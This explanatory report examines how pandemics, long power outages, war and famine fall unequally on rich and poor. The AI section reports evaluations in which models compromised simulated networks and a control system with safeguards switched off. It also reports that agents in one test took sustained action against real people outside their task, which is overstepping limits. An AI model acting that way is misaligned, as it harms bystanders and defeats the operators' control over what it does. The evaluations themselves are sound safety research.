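A country can therefore have worse care at every age and a lower average fatality rate. Suppose that 20% of a rich country's people are old, and that the virus kills 4% of the old people it infects and 0.1% of the young. The average is 0.88%. In a poor country where only 3% are old, the virus could kill three times as many at each age (12% and 0.3%), and the average would be 0.65%. (All these numbers are invented.)

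In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) estimated how deadly the disease would be in 187 countries, assuming that patients everywhere would receive the same care as patients in France. They began with French fatality rates by age and sex and used Italian records to separate people with chronic illnesses from those without. Applying the resulting rates to each country's population gave a predicted fatality rate of 0.11% in Western Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in high-income Asia Pacific.

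To correct for that, Ghisolfi and colleagues looked at another lung infection, respiratory syncytial virus, in children under five. Children that young rarely have chronic diseases, so differences in their death rates should mostly reflect medical care. Among severe cases, the odds of death were about 7.4 times as high in low-income countries as in high-income ones. The correction raised the prediction for Western Sub-Saharan Africa to about 0.4%, still well below the rate for high-income Asia Pacific. The highest prediction, 1.45%, was for Eastern Europe, which has an old population, much chronic illness and weaker hospitals than Western Europe.

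At a given age, an infected person's predicted risk of dying was higher in low-income countries than in high-income ones, even though the average risk across all ages was lower in low-income countries. For a man in his sixties with a chronic illness, the predicted risk was 7.4% in a low-income country and 2.0% in a high-income one.

These are predictions, and a children's infection is a rough guide to the care of adults. When Ghisolfi and colleagues compared their predictions with six antibody surveys of random samples of people, the correlation was 0.61. Only one survey, from Brazil, came from outside the high-income countries. They had predicted 0.80% there, and the survey implied 1.00%.

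Counts of excess deaths broadly fit the prediction. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) estimates 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) attributes 53% of the total to lower-middle-income countries, 28% to upper-middle-income countries, 15% to high-income countries and 4% to low-income countries. High-income countries' share of deaths was close to their share of the world's population (about 16%), while low-income countries' share of deaths was half their share of population (about 8%). India had an estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, almost a third of the total.

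The figure for the poorest countries is also the least certain. Only 100 of WHO's 194 member states had monthly national death counts, including 6 of the 47 in its Africa region. For most of the others, Msemburi and colleagues predicted deaths from a country's characteristics, including the number of COVID-19 deaths it had reported. A country that tests few people reports few such deaths, which may have lowered the estimate, although the model also used the share of tests that came back positive.

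The regional pattern is easier to trust because more of the worst-hit countries had good death registers. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* puts excess mortality over the two years at about 270 per 100,000 people in central and eastern Europe and central Asia, 199 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 90 in the high-income region. Bulgaria had the highest rate, about 521 per 100,000. Middle-income countries with many old people and moderate health care did worst. Ghisolfi and colleagues had predicted this for Eastern Europe before most of those deaths occurred.

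### Rich and poor districts

Comparing districts of one city removes most of the differences in climate, government and registration. *Socioeconomic status determines COVID-19 incidence and related mortality in Santiago, Chile* (Mena, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) covers the city's 34 municipalities. Travellers from wealthy municipalities brought the virus to Chile in March 2020. By June, San Ramón, one of the poorest, had the highest weekly death rate, at 4.4 per 10,000 people. In Vitacura, the richest, the weekly rate never rose above 1.6.

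People in poor municipalities were more exposed because fewer of them could stay at home. Mobile phone data show that movement fell by up to 61% during the full lockdown in the two richest municipalities and by about 40% in the poorest. Early testing was also concentrated in rich areas, so official figures left out many infections elsewhere. As a result, the authorities prepared for a smaller outbreak than poor districts already had.

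An infected person was also more likely to die in a poor municipality, especially when young. Mena and colleagues estimate that the infection fatality rate in the poorest quarter of municipalities was higher than in the richest quarter by these factors:

| Age | Poorest quarter relative to richest |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3.1 times |
| 40 to 60 | 1.7 times |
| 60 to 80 | 1.4 times |
| Over 80 | No clear difference |

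Santiago's poorer southern and western zones had a quarter as many hospital beds per person as the richer eastern zone. More than 90% of COVID-19 deaths in the poorer zones happened outside health facilities, compared with 55% in the east. Mena and colleagues had to infer how many people of each age were infected, so their estimates of the share of infected people who died depend on their model. The gap in that share between poor and rich districts disappears after age 80, and they suggest this is because people who reach that age in a poor district may be unusually healthy.

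The same split by age appears between countries. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) compared New York City with other populations that had good antibody surveys. Infected people under 65 died more often where incomes were lower, but income made no detectable difference among those over 65. Few populations qualified, but Santiago showed the same pattern, which makes the finding more credible. *Epidemiological characteristics and outcomes of COVID-19 cases* also found that the most deprived quarter of areas in Barcelona had the highest death rate after adjusting for age.

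Within cities, COVID-19 killed poorer people at higher rates, as epidemics usually do, but international comparisons hid this pattern because poor countries have younger populations. National income may also have mattered more as time passed. *Mortality in Four Waves of COVID-19 Is Differently Associated with Healthcare Capacities* (Yao, Graff and colleagues, 2022) found that deaths per reported case rose with national income in the first wave and fell with it in later ones. That measure is weak because it falls whenever a country tests more people. In France it dropped from 21.5% to 1.2% between the first two waves, and better treatment can't explain most of that drop.

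### The order in which countries got vaccines

Vaccines gave rich countries an advantage they had lacked in the first months. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) lists when twenty low- and lower-middle-income countries began vaccinating. The United States had started on 14 December 2020. Indonesia followed in mid-January, eight of the twenty countries started in February, seven in March, and Zambia in mid-April. The number of doses given per person differed much more than the start dates. By October 2021, richer countries had given more than 100 doses per 100 people, lower-middle-income countries slightly more than 40, and low-income countries 3.6.

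Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented up to 8 December 2021. They fitted a model of transmission to each country's excess deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. Dividing their totals by population gives death rates for each income group (China is not included):

| Countries | Fully vaccinated | Deaths per 10,000 people | Deaths prevented per 10,000 | Deaths per 10,000 without vaccines |
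|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 68.8% | 21 | 66 | 87 |
| Upper-middle-income | 50.1% | 41 | 37 | 78 |
| Lower-middle-income | 29.8% | 29 | 22 | 51 |
| Low-income | 3.6% | 16 | 3 | 19 |

Without vaccines, the death rate in low-income countries would have been about a fifth of the rate in high-income countries, rather than about four-fifths. Vaccines removed most of the disadvantage that rich countries had from their older populations, but did very little for the poorest countries. The figures in the last column are probably too high for rich countries, because Watson and colleagues assumed that governments and people would have behaved the same way without a vaccine. Many would have kept restrictions for longer.

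Part of the unequal distribution of vaccines was defensible because it saved lives. An 80-year-old in Italy was in far more danger than a 25-year-old in Uganda, and a world government that cared only about preventing deaths would have sent many of the first doses to countries with old populations. *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* supports this. In its model, dividing doses by the number of people over 65 was among the best simple rules, while letting rich countries take most of the supply led to about 900 additional deaths per million. It was harder to defend the later decisions of countries with ample supplies to vaccinate young adults and then give boosters while old people in poor countries still had no first dose.

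Gozzi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of late delivery from that of short supply. Their models suggest that vaccinating the twenty countries at the US rate per person would have prevented between 54% and 94% of the deaths in the year to October 2021, and that delivering the same few doses from the US starting date would have prevented 6% to 50%. Supply therefore mattered more than the starting date in most places. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* reports that sending doses abroad need not have harmed donor countries much, as long as they still vaccinated their most vulnerable people in time and kept some restrictions for longer.

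### Whether plague killed rich and poor alike

The Black Death killed an estimated 30% to 50% of Europeans between 1347 and 1351, when there was no vaccine or effective treatment for plague. Link and Phelan argued that resources protect people only against dangers that somebody knows how to avoid. If they are right, wealth should have made less difference during the Black Death than it did in 2021.

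According to Curtis and Roosen (2017), in *The sex‐selective impact of the Black Death and recurring plagues*, historians long regarded the Black Death as a "universal killer", even after they had found that later plagues were selective. Skeletal evidence has since challenged that view. DeWitte's *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* (2014) describes work on East Smithfield, a London cemetery for victims of the epidemic. Older adults had been more likely to die than younger ones, as had people whose bones and teeth showed signs of earlier illness or hunger, such as short stature and enamel defects.

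Frailty of this kind isn't the same as poverty, though poor children were presumably hungry more often. Judging by their bones, Londoners who died of plague were smaller than those of other periods, but *A Heavy Issue* notes that earlier famines may have stunted the whole population, in which case the victims would have been no smaller than the survivors. Plague pits also hold more healthy people than one would expect if the disease had mainly killed the frail.

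Tax and parish records give more direct evidence about wealth, but the results are mixed. In an epidemic in the French city of Dijon in 1400, taxpayers with low assessments died more often, but *Mortality and demographic recovery in early post-black death epidemics* found that this held only for those who had recently registered. Those registered a year earlier died at almost twice the rate. Established poor households and new rich ones had no added risk. Many of the newly registered had no relatives in the city, so the poor among them may have died more often because they had nobody to help them.

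Alfani and Bonetti (2018), in *A survival analysis of the last great European plagues*, followed the inhabitants of Nonantola, a town in northern Italy, through the plague of 1630, probably the worst in Italy since the Black Death. The risk of dying rose with age up to 40–60 and with household size, but not with poverty or lower social position. This result comes from one town and may not hold for others. In a wider review of epidemics and poverty, Alfani argues that some very lethal epidemics reduced inequality partly by killing the poor, in addition to any effect on wages. How much they reduced inequality in this way depended on the disease, and the pattern continued with cholera in the nineteenth century.

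The two sides are partly describing different outbreaks and measuring different kinds of disadvantage. Very high mortality also limits how unequal death rates can be. If plague killed 40% of a city's rich, the poor could have died at no more than two and a half times that rate. A chronicler who saw bodies carried out of large and small houses would have had good reason to call plague a universal killer, even if the poor died considerably more often.

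### If AI helped to cause an outbreak

AI could contribute to an outbreak by helping someone cause one deliberately, or by speeding up legitimate research that then goes wrong. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that general-purpose systems could supply expert-level information relevant to biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons. The report also said it is hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still prevent people from acting on this information.

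If AI only makes an outbreak more likely, past epidemics are a direct guide to who would die. But AI could also change the response, for instance by helping researchers design a vaccine. Differences in deaths between groups would then depend mainly on where the outbreak began, which ages it killed, who could avoid infection, and who received protection first.

Where an outbreak starts matters less if the disease spreads easily. An accident would probably begin near a laboratory, and many advanced laboratories are in rich cities. But COVID-19 entered Santiago through its wealthiest districts and within three months was killing more people in its poorest. Rich people could be the first victims of an engineered disease and still make up a small share of total deaths. The place of release would matter far more for a disease that did not pass from person to person, because the victims would mostly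 be people nearby. An attack of that kind on a rich city could reverse the usual pattern of poorer people suffering most, though it would probably kill fewer people than a pandemic.

The ages a disease puts at risk are probably its most important feature when comparing countries. COVID-19 spared the young, so Western Sub-Saharan Africa had a predicted fatality rate about 0.4 times that of high-income Asia Pacific despite much weaker care. If a disease were equally dangerous at every age, a young population would offer no protection, and only the difference in care would remain. That difference could make an infected person's odds of dying about seven times as high in a low-income country, according to the estimate Ghisolfi and colleagues used. The 1918 virus killed mainly young adults, and a new disease with the same age pattern would hit young countries much harder than COVID-19 did. The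 fact that an AI system helped cause an outbreak is no reason to expect one age pattern over the other.

That sevenfold figure depends on ordinary medical care saving many patients. If an illness killed most patients whatever their doctors did, the gap in fatality between rich and poor countries would shrink, and the remaining differences in death rates would depend mainly on who caught it. Office workers with savings could stay at home, as they did in Santiago, while people who drive buses or sell food for a day's income could not. Large households would also spread the disease, as they seem to have done in Nonantola. Within most countries, poorer people would therefore probably still die at higher rates.

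A vaccine or drug could widen the gap again, depending on when it arrived. If it came after most people had been infected, it would change little for anyone. If it came early but in short supply, the countries that owned the factories or had signed the first contracts would probably protect their own people, and later deaths would be concentrated elsewhere. AI might make such early shortages more common by speeding up vaccine design. Faster design would not by itself produce more doses, and in the models of Gozzi and colleagues, poor countries gained much more from additional doses than from an earlier start. A drug that many countries could make cheaply and store without refrigeration would do more to reduce this inequality than one that a few companies could supply sooner.

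The strongest reason to doubt that rich countries would fare better in a severe outbreak is that their supplies could run short. Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, made this argument against the projection of Murray and colleagues, CIDRAP News reported in 2006. He said that rich countries relied on just-in-time deliveries, had almost no spare hospital capacity and got about 80% of their medicines from abroad. He expected that they would be lucky to have even the medical care of 1918. People who grow their own food might cope better with shortages.

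COVID-19 only partly tested whether essential services can survive a severe epidemic. Hospitals ran short of equipment and some deliveries failed, but most people of working age survived infection, and enough of them kept working to run power stations, ports and water plants. A disease that killed several per cent of working-age adults could keep many more away from their jobs through illness or fear. Rich countries might then lose many of the services that normally protect them, and people who had never caught the disease could die for lack of insulin or clean water.

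## Long failures of power, water and communications

A long power cut can deprive people of insulin and clean water even when every doctor and engineer is healthy. The best-studied case followed Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico, a US territory, on 20 September 2017. The storm destroyed the electricity grid and left 3.4 million people without power (Lugo and Rivera, 2023, *A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria*). A survey led by Harvard researchers found that the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone service (summarised in PreventionWeb's *Study estimates a prolonged increase in death rate in Puerto Rico*). Maria is an imperfect guide to outages with other causes because the storm also wrecked houses and roads, but wind and floodwater probably caused only a small share of the deaths.

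### Counting the dead in Puerto Rico

The first official death count was 64. To confirm that a death was related to the disaster, officials had to bring the body to the capital, San Juan, or send a medical examiner to it. Few deaths from a missed treatment or a worsening illness went through that process.

The Harvard team visited 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018 and asked who had died. From the answers, it estimated an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people between the storm and the end of 2017, compared with 8.8 a year earlier. Across the island, the difference amounts to 4,645 additional deaths, with a 95% interval from 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because a sample of that size probably includes only a few dozen deaths in three months, each representing several hundred on the whole island.

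Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, used the death register instead. They projected expected deaths from records going back to 2010, allowing for season, age, sex and the development level of each municipality. Their main difficulty was that 241,251 people, about 8% of the island's population, had left by the end of February 2018, according to GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying* (2018). A smaller population would have had fewer deaths in normal conditions, so ignoring the departures would set the baseline too high.

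Santos-Burgoa and colleagues estimated 1,191 excess deaths from September to February using census figures, and 2,975 after accounting for the people who left. They preferred the second estimate, but its 95% interval of 2,658 to 3,290 understates the uncertainty, since the choice of population figures alone changed the result by almost 1,800. Their preferred scenario had reached 2,097 deaths by the end of December, well inside the Harvard interval, so the two teams' findings are closer than their headline numbers. Both teams' estimates are many times the first official count.

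### Which Puerto Ricans died

Deaths on the island as a whole were 22% above the expected number. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found that deaths were 43% above expected in the least developed municipalities and 33% above expected among men aged 65 and over. Older men die at a much higher rate than other people in normal times, so their 33% rise meant many more extra deaths per 1,000 people than the 43% rise in the least developed municipalities.

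For the first two months, death rates were above normal everywhere. GW Today reports that they returned to the expected level by November in the richest municipalities and by December in the middle ones, but were still above normal in the poorest when the study ended in February. Older men's risk also stayed high throughout. More than half of the excess deaths came after October, so a count that stopped after two months would have missed most of them and understated the gap between rich and poor.

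A later study did not find that poverty mattered. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, divided the island into census tracts (small areas the size of a neighbourhood) and looked for clusters with unusually high mortality from chronic disease. They identified 45 tracts that became such "hot spots" only after the storm, and compared them with 500 that were never unusually high or low:

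| Characteristic of the tract | Odds of becoming a hot spot, relative to tracts below the median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Many buildings with ten or more homes | 3.71 | 1.87 to 7.34 |
| Many households without a vehicle | 2.57 | 1.35 to 4.91 |
| Many people aged 65 or over | 2.45 | 1.29 to 4.67 |
| Low income | 1.27 | 0.69 to 2.34 |
| High poverty | 0.87 | 0.47 to 1.60 |
| Many overcrowded homes | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.36 |

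This is weaker evidence against an effect of poverty than it appears. Cowan and colleagues did not adjust death rates for age, so a tract could become a hot spot partly because many old people lived there. The intervals for income and poverty are also wide enough to include a moderate effect. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues did adjust for age and compared each group with its own past, which is the better test of whether the disaster hit poor places harder.

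The tract results are more useful for suggesting who needs help. Someone without a car can't easily reach a clinic that still has power. A power cut may stop the lift and the water pump in a tall building, but many of Puerto Rico's apartment blocks house older people, which may explain part of the association between apartment blocks and mortality. Cowan and colleagues suggest that overcrowding may have been associated with lower mortality because sick people in full households had somebody to look after them.

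### Shorter failures in Texas and Spain

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze gas equipment and power plants in Texas, and the grid operator cut off customers to keep the system from collapsing. Almost 70% of people on the state's main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and almost half lost water (The Texas Tribune, *Almost 70% of ERCOT customers lost power during winter storm, study finds*, 2021).

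Texas's final count of deaths from the 2021 blackout was 246. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in a single week, with a range of 426 to 978, and the economist Ariel Karlinsky later put the figure at 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). Karlinsky blames the outage more than the cold because deaths did not jump in neighbouring states, which had severe weather but kept their power. The comparison is persuasive, though houses in states with colder winters may also hold heat better.

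Nursing homes allow a closer comparison, because some lost power or water while others in the same state did not. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-stay residents. Weekly mortality was falling everywhere as COVID-19 vaccines arrived, but it fell by 0.13 percentage points less in homes that had reported an outage. The difference was 0.60 points in homes that lost both power and water, while homes that lost only one showed no clear effect. The analysis left out the week of the storm and the week after it, so it measures delayed deaths. Uneven vaccination could account for some of the gap, but the two groups had followed similar trends before the storm.

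The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was larger and much shorter. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain on that day and the next two (95% interval 28 to 300), compared with seven confirmed deaths. An estimated 98 of the excess deaths were among women aged 85 and over. There was no clear excess in Portugal.

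These numbers could still be partly due to chance. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates 147 excess deaths in Spain, with an interval that includes zero, and reports larger excesses at eleven other times in the 162 days used for comparison. It also finds the largest rise among people aged 65 to 84 rather than the very old. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate falls to 72 and is compatible with no excess, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days early. Richer and poorer regions showed no clear difference, although nobody recorded when each area got its power back.

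Dividing deaths by the number of people affected and the length of the outage gives a rough comparison of the three cases. This assumes about 20 million people lost power in Texas and 45 million in mainland Spain.

| Outage | Average length | Excess deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people affected | Deaths per 100,000 for each day without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days | 2,975 | 88 | 1.0 |
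| Texas, 2021 | 42 hours | 814 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Spain, 2025 | 10 hours | 167 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The death rate in Puerto Rico was more than 200 times that in Spain, but the outage lasted about 200 times as long. The death rates per day differ by less than a factor of three, and extreme cold could explain why the Texas rate is the highest. This suggests that the length of an outage matters more than almost anything else about it, but the Spanish figure is too uncertain, and the circumstances too different, to establish a constant daily risk.

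### From outage to death

Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, needs electricity and clean water, and most patients need it several times a week. Puerto Rico's dialysis centres lost power, and their generators were not designed to run for long. Lugo and Rivera estimate 129 excess deaths from kidney failure by the end of March 2018. In Texas, clinics closed and their patients called ambulances to reach hospitals. The hospitals were on emergency power and short of water, so they admitted people slowly, and the waiting ambulances could not answer other calls, BuzzFeed News reported.

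Other patients depend on equipment at home. More than 30% of the households in the Harvard survey reported interruptions to medical care, most often trouble getting medicines or powering breathing equipment. Families attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or missed care. Insulin spoils if it stays warm too long. Lugo and Rivera estimate 252 excess deaths from diabetes, about 60% of them before the end of October, which would fit a sudden loss of refrigeration and supplies. Heart disease caused the most excess deaths of any named condition (587), and the excess lasted for months.

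Water failures cause infections. A month after Hurricane Maria, 20 of Puerto Rico's 51 wastewater treatment plants were still out of service. Lugo and Rivera estimate that there were 153 excess deaths from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and suggest that a lack of drinking water contributed to them.

Weather can kill much faster than illness. Texas attributed 161 of the 246 deaths it recognised to extreme cold, according to Insurance Journal (2022), and most of the people who died of hypothermia were 60 or older. It attributed only 25 to existing illness made worse, but that figure is probably far too low, because weekly death data analysed by BuzzFeed News show a jump of more than 200 deaths from heart disease alone. Backup heat and power can also be dangerous. Carbon monoxide from generators, grills and car engines killed 19 Texans, and hospitals and clinics treated more than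 1,400 people for poisoning, according to *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States, 2021*.

Communications failures make all of this worse, because people can't call for help and officials don't know where to send it. During the Iberian blackout, Spain's system for monitoring deaths stopped receiving reports for several days. A government could manage without those figures in a ten-hour outage, but in a long one it would need them to find out where people were dying.

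Choices about repair partly determine who waits longest. Engineers usually reconnect hospitals first and then the lines that serve the most customers. This restores power to the most people quickly but leaves remote settlements, which are often poor, until last. In Texas, the grid operator and local utilities also had to choose whom to disconnect. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* identified the 106 worst-affected of the 786 census tracts in Harris County, which includes Houston, by their unusually low activity. Their median household income was $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county, and they had larger shares of Black and Hispanic residents. The utilities may not have intended to favour rich areas, since protecting the circuits that supply hospitals and city centres, for instance, also protects people who live nearby.

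### Cyberattacks with AI and errors by AI

AI could make failures like these more likely by helping people attack the computers that utilities rely on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had given the network stronger security than earlier ones and had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

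The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore good evidence that such models can defeat a well-built but undefended network, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat a utility whose staff would notice an intruder and respond. Britain's cyber security agency still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

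Attacking a power grid also differs from attacking a company network. AISI separately simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that operates physical machinery. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat this simulation, in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. People have attacked real grids without AI, as in Ukraine in 2015, but engineers there restored supply within hours. To cause an outage as long as Puerto Rico's, an attacker would have to do lasting physical damage or strike again faster than engineers could recover. That is much harder than entering a network, and AISI's results do not show that AI can do it.

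Cheap attacks could change who is exposed even if each one does little harm. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and about $50 of computing. Small water companies and rural hospitals are rarely worth attacking when an attack takes a skilled team months, but they might be at $50, and they have the least money for defence.

Failures can also happen without an attacker. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that a panel of experts attributed the Iberian blackout to a combination of factors, including the system's inability to control excessive voltage. An AI system running part of a grid could worsen a similar problem by misreading a rare situation, or prevent the failure by reacting faster than a human operator. AI agents also sometimes exceed their instructions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)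 describes how agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests took sustained action against real people, which was outside their task.

Who dies in a long outage could depend on how many utilities use the same AI system and what goal the operator sets for it. If many utilities used the same system, a single fault might disable them all at once, and none could send crews to the others. Texas cities that would normally have helped each other could not do so in 2021 because they were all in trouble. A system told to minimise the economic value of lost electricity would tend to disconnect poor homes before offices and factories, even if the software worked correctly. If the operator told it to protect people who depend on medical equipment, it might share out a shortage better than utilities do now, provided that it had an accurate list of those people.

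### Whether digitised countries would lose more

Rich countries rely on electricity and computers for almost everything, so they are more exposed if these fail. They would have a higher death rate than poor countries only if this greater exposure outweighed poor countries' greater vulnerability.

Suppose an attack shuts down the whole grid in two countries. In this invented example, everyone in the rich country has electricity at home, but only half of the people in the poor one do. The share of people who lose power at home is therefore twice as high in the rich country. Its death rate is higher only if people who lose power in the poor country are less than twice as likely to die as those who lose it in the rich country. This comparison overstates the difference in exposure if people without electricity at home still depend on powered hospitals, water pumps and phone masts, as they may.

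Vulnerability here includes the length of the outage, which usually favours the rich country because it has more repair crews, spare parts, generators and money. If each day without power were equally dangerous in both countries, the poor country would need to restore supply in less than twice the time the rich one took. That seems unlikely if the rich country's engineers need two days and the poor country has to wait weeks for imported equipment.

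But a day without power may be more dangerous in a rich country. It has more people over 85, the group that accounted for most of Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate for Spain, and more people who need dialysis or home oxygen to stay alive. Where few people can get dialysis, a blackout kills few people with kidney failure because most have already died. As with COVID-19, a poorer country can also be safer because fewer of its people live to the ages most at risk.

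Greater exposure is especially likely to outweigh a rich country's advantages when a failure hardly touches poor countries. For example, if an electronic payment system collapsed that 90% of people used in the rich country and 15% in the poor one, people in the rich country would be six times as exposed. People in the poor country would have to be more than six times as vulnerable to have the higher death rate. But a payment failure that engineers fixed in a few days would probably kill few people anywhere, so even if the rich country had the higher death rate, the number of deaths might be small.

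The other situation is an outage that rich countries can't repair quickly, perhaps because it affects many of them at once and they compete for the same crews and parts. They would lose their main advantage but still have older populations and depend more on electricity. Puerto Rico is poorer than any US state but belongs to one of the richest countries in the world, and its households still went an average of 84 days without electricity. Rich countries can also be unprepared. In November 2026, British MPs warned that the United Kingdom was not ready for future cyber threats (Kelly, 2026, *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance*).

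Even if rich countries had a higher death rate than poor ones, the poor within them would probably still be at greater risk in a long outage. Money may matter little in a ten-hour blackout, because frail people are in danger before it can do much to help them, and the Spanish data show no clear link with regional income. In an outage of several months, people have time to buy fuel, move in with relatives who have power, or leave. Almost a quarter of a million people left Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. Those who could not afford to leave, or were too ill to travel, had to wait for power to return.

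## War and the loss of food supplies

Wars also cut off electricity, water and medical care, often because an army attacks them deliberately. Weapons cause a war's *direct deaths*, while its *indirect deaths* come from the hunger, disease and loss of care that follow, sometimes years later and far from the fighting. Software that helps an army choose targets affects direct deaths first, but a mistake that starts or widens a war can add to both kinds.

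Most people killed directly by war are men. Urdal and Che's *War and Gender Inequalities in Health* reports that men and boys made up 81% of reported war deaths in surveys from 13 countries. Most soldiers are men, and armies also kill male civilians because they might fight, as Serbian militias did in Bosnia and Kosovo. Other civilians die mainly because they live or work near something an army wants to destroy.

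Indirect deaths are harder to count than direct ones, as they are after a natural disaster. *The Unequal Burden of War* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2006) gives some evidence of their scale. About 40% of Bosnia's medical equipment was out of use during and after its civil war, and death rates in some refugee camps have reached 100 times the normal rate. One study it cites estimated that the civil wars of 1991 to 1997 caused the loss of 12 million years of healthy life in 1999 alone, and perhaps another 3 million in neighbouring countries. That was nearly twice the direct loss from all the wars under way in 1999.

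### Women and men in wartime

Plümper and Neumayer studied whether indirect deaths among women outweigh direct deaths among men in war. They used the ratio of women's to men's life expectancy, as in their later work on natural disasters, and covered 106 countries from 1975 to 2002. On average, women lived about 7% longer than men, a ratio of 107. Wars between states lowered the ratio by 0.38 points and civil wars by 0.35. Civil wars between ethnic groups accounted for the whole civil war effect. Ethnic civil wars in countries whose central government had collapsed lowered the ratio by 0.79 points.

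These effects are small. In the paper's example, men live to 60 on average and women to 64.8, a ratio of 108 to 100. If an ethnic war in a collapsed state takes two years off men's lives, it takes 2.62 years off women's. A proportional loss for women would be 2.16 years, so they lose a little under six months more than that.

The effect could grow in a long war. The equation carries about 89% of each year's ratio into the next, so if a civil war never ended, the drop would approach

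0.35 ÷ (1 − 0.89) ≈ 3.2 points

Ethnic civil wars in the data lasted almost twelve years on average, long enough for most of that drop to build up.

In war, as after natural disasters, women lose maternity care and often eat last when food is short. In rebel-held parts of Congo, the Red Cross found maternal mortality of 3%. Soldiers also rape women, and in some wars they did so to spread HIV.

The finding for ethnic civil wars is more robust than the one for wars between states. When Plümper and Neumayer re-estimated their models on random resamples of the data, one interval for wars between states just included zero. Greene (2011), in *Fixed Effects Vector Decomposition*, later showed that their statistical method understates uncertainty for variables that rarely change within a country, such as war. Plümper and Neumayer's life expectancy figures are also unreliable for brief mass killings.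 A household survey suggests that the 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed more men than women, but the figures show a larger fall in life expectancy for women.

They also counted a war only in the country where the fighting happened. NATO's 1999 war against Yugoslavia therefore counts for Yugoslavia but not for the countries that bombed it. This makes sense for a study of hunger and disease, because a country that fights abroad mostly avoids both.

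### How people starve when there is food

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose the means to obtain food, which can happen even where there is plenty of it. Sen called the food that a person can lawfully obtain, by growing it, buying it or receiving it from the state, that person's *entitlement*. For someone who owns no land and lives on a wage, it is roughly

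food per day = daily wage ÷ price of food

Sen's main case was the famine of 1943 in Bengal, a province of British India, which killed between two and three million people. Official crop figures put the food supply only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above its level in 1941, when there was no famine. But military spending had pushed up prices, Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports, and traders were holding back stocks because they expected prices to rise further. A maund of rice (about 37 kg) cost 13 to 14 rupees in December 1942 and 37 rupees in August 1943. If a labourer earned half a rupee a day (an invented figure), a day's wage would have bought 1.4 kg of rice in December and 0.5 kg in August.

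A person's chance of ruin therefore depended heavily on occupation:

| Group | What it exchanged for food | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishermen and boatmen | Fish and transport | Officials had removed boats so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them | Among the highest rates of destitution |
| Farm labourers | Money wages | Wages rose far less than the price of rice | High rate of destitution |
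| Craftsmen and barbers | Goods and services that customers could do without | Customers spent their money on rice instead | Earnings bought much less rice |
| Peasants and sharecroppers | Rice that they grew | Rice became more valuable | Lowest rates of destitution |
| Employees of Calcutta's government and large firms | Wages and subsidised rice | The subsidised supplies continued | Mostly protected |

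A sharecropper and a farm labourer in the same village could be almost equally poor in a normal year. But the sharecropper was paid a share of the crop, which kept its value as food when prices rose.

The main objection is that the harvest was much worse than Sen believed. Tauger (2003), in *Entitlement, Shortage and the 1943 Bengal Famine*, pointed out that the official figures were forecasts rather than measurements. Two research stations measured their yields, and a fungal disease had destroyed much of their 1942 crop. Two stations can't represent a whole province, but the forecasts are no better a guide to how far supply fell.

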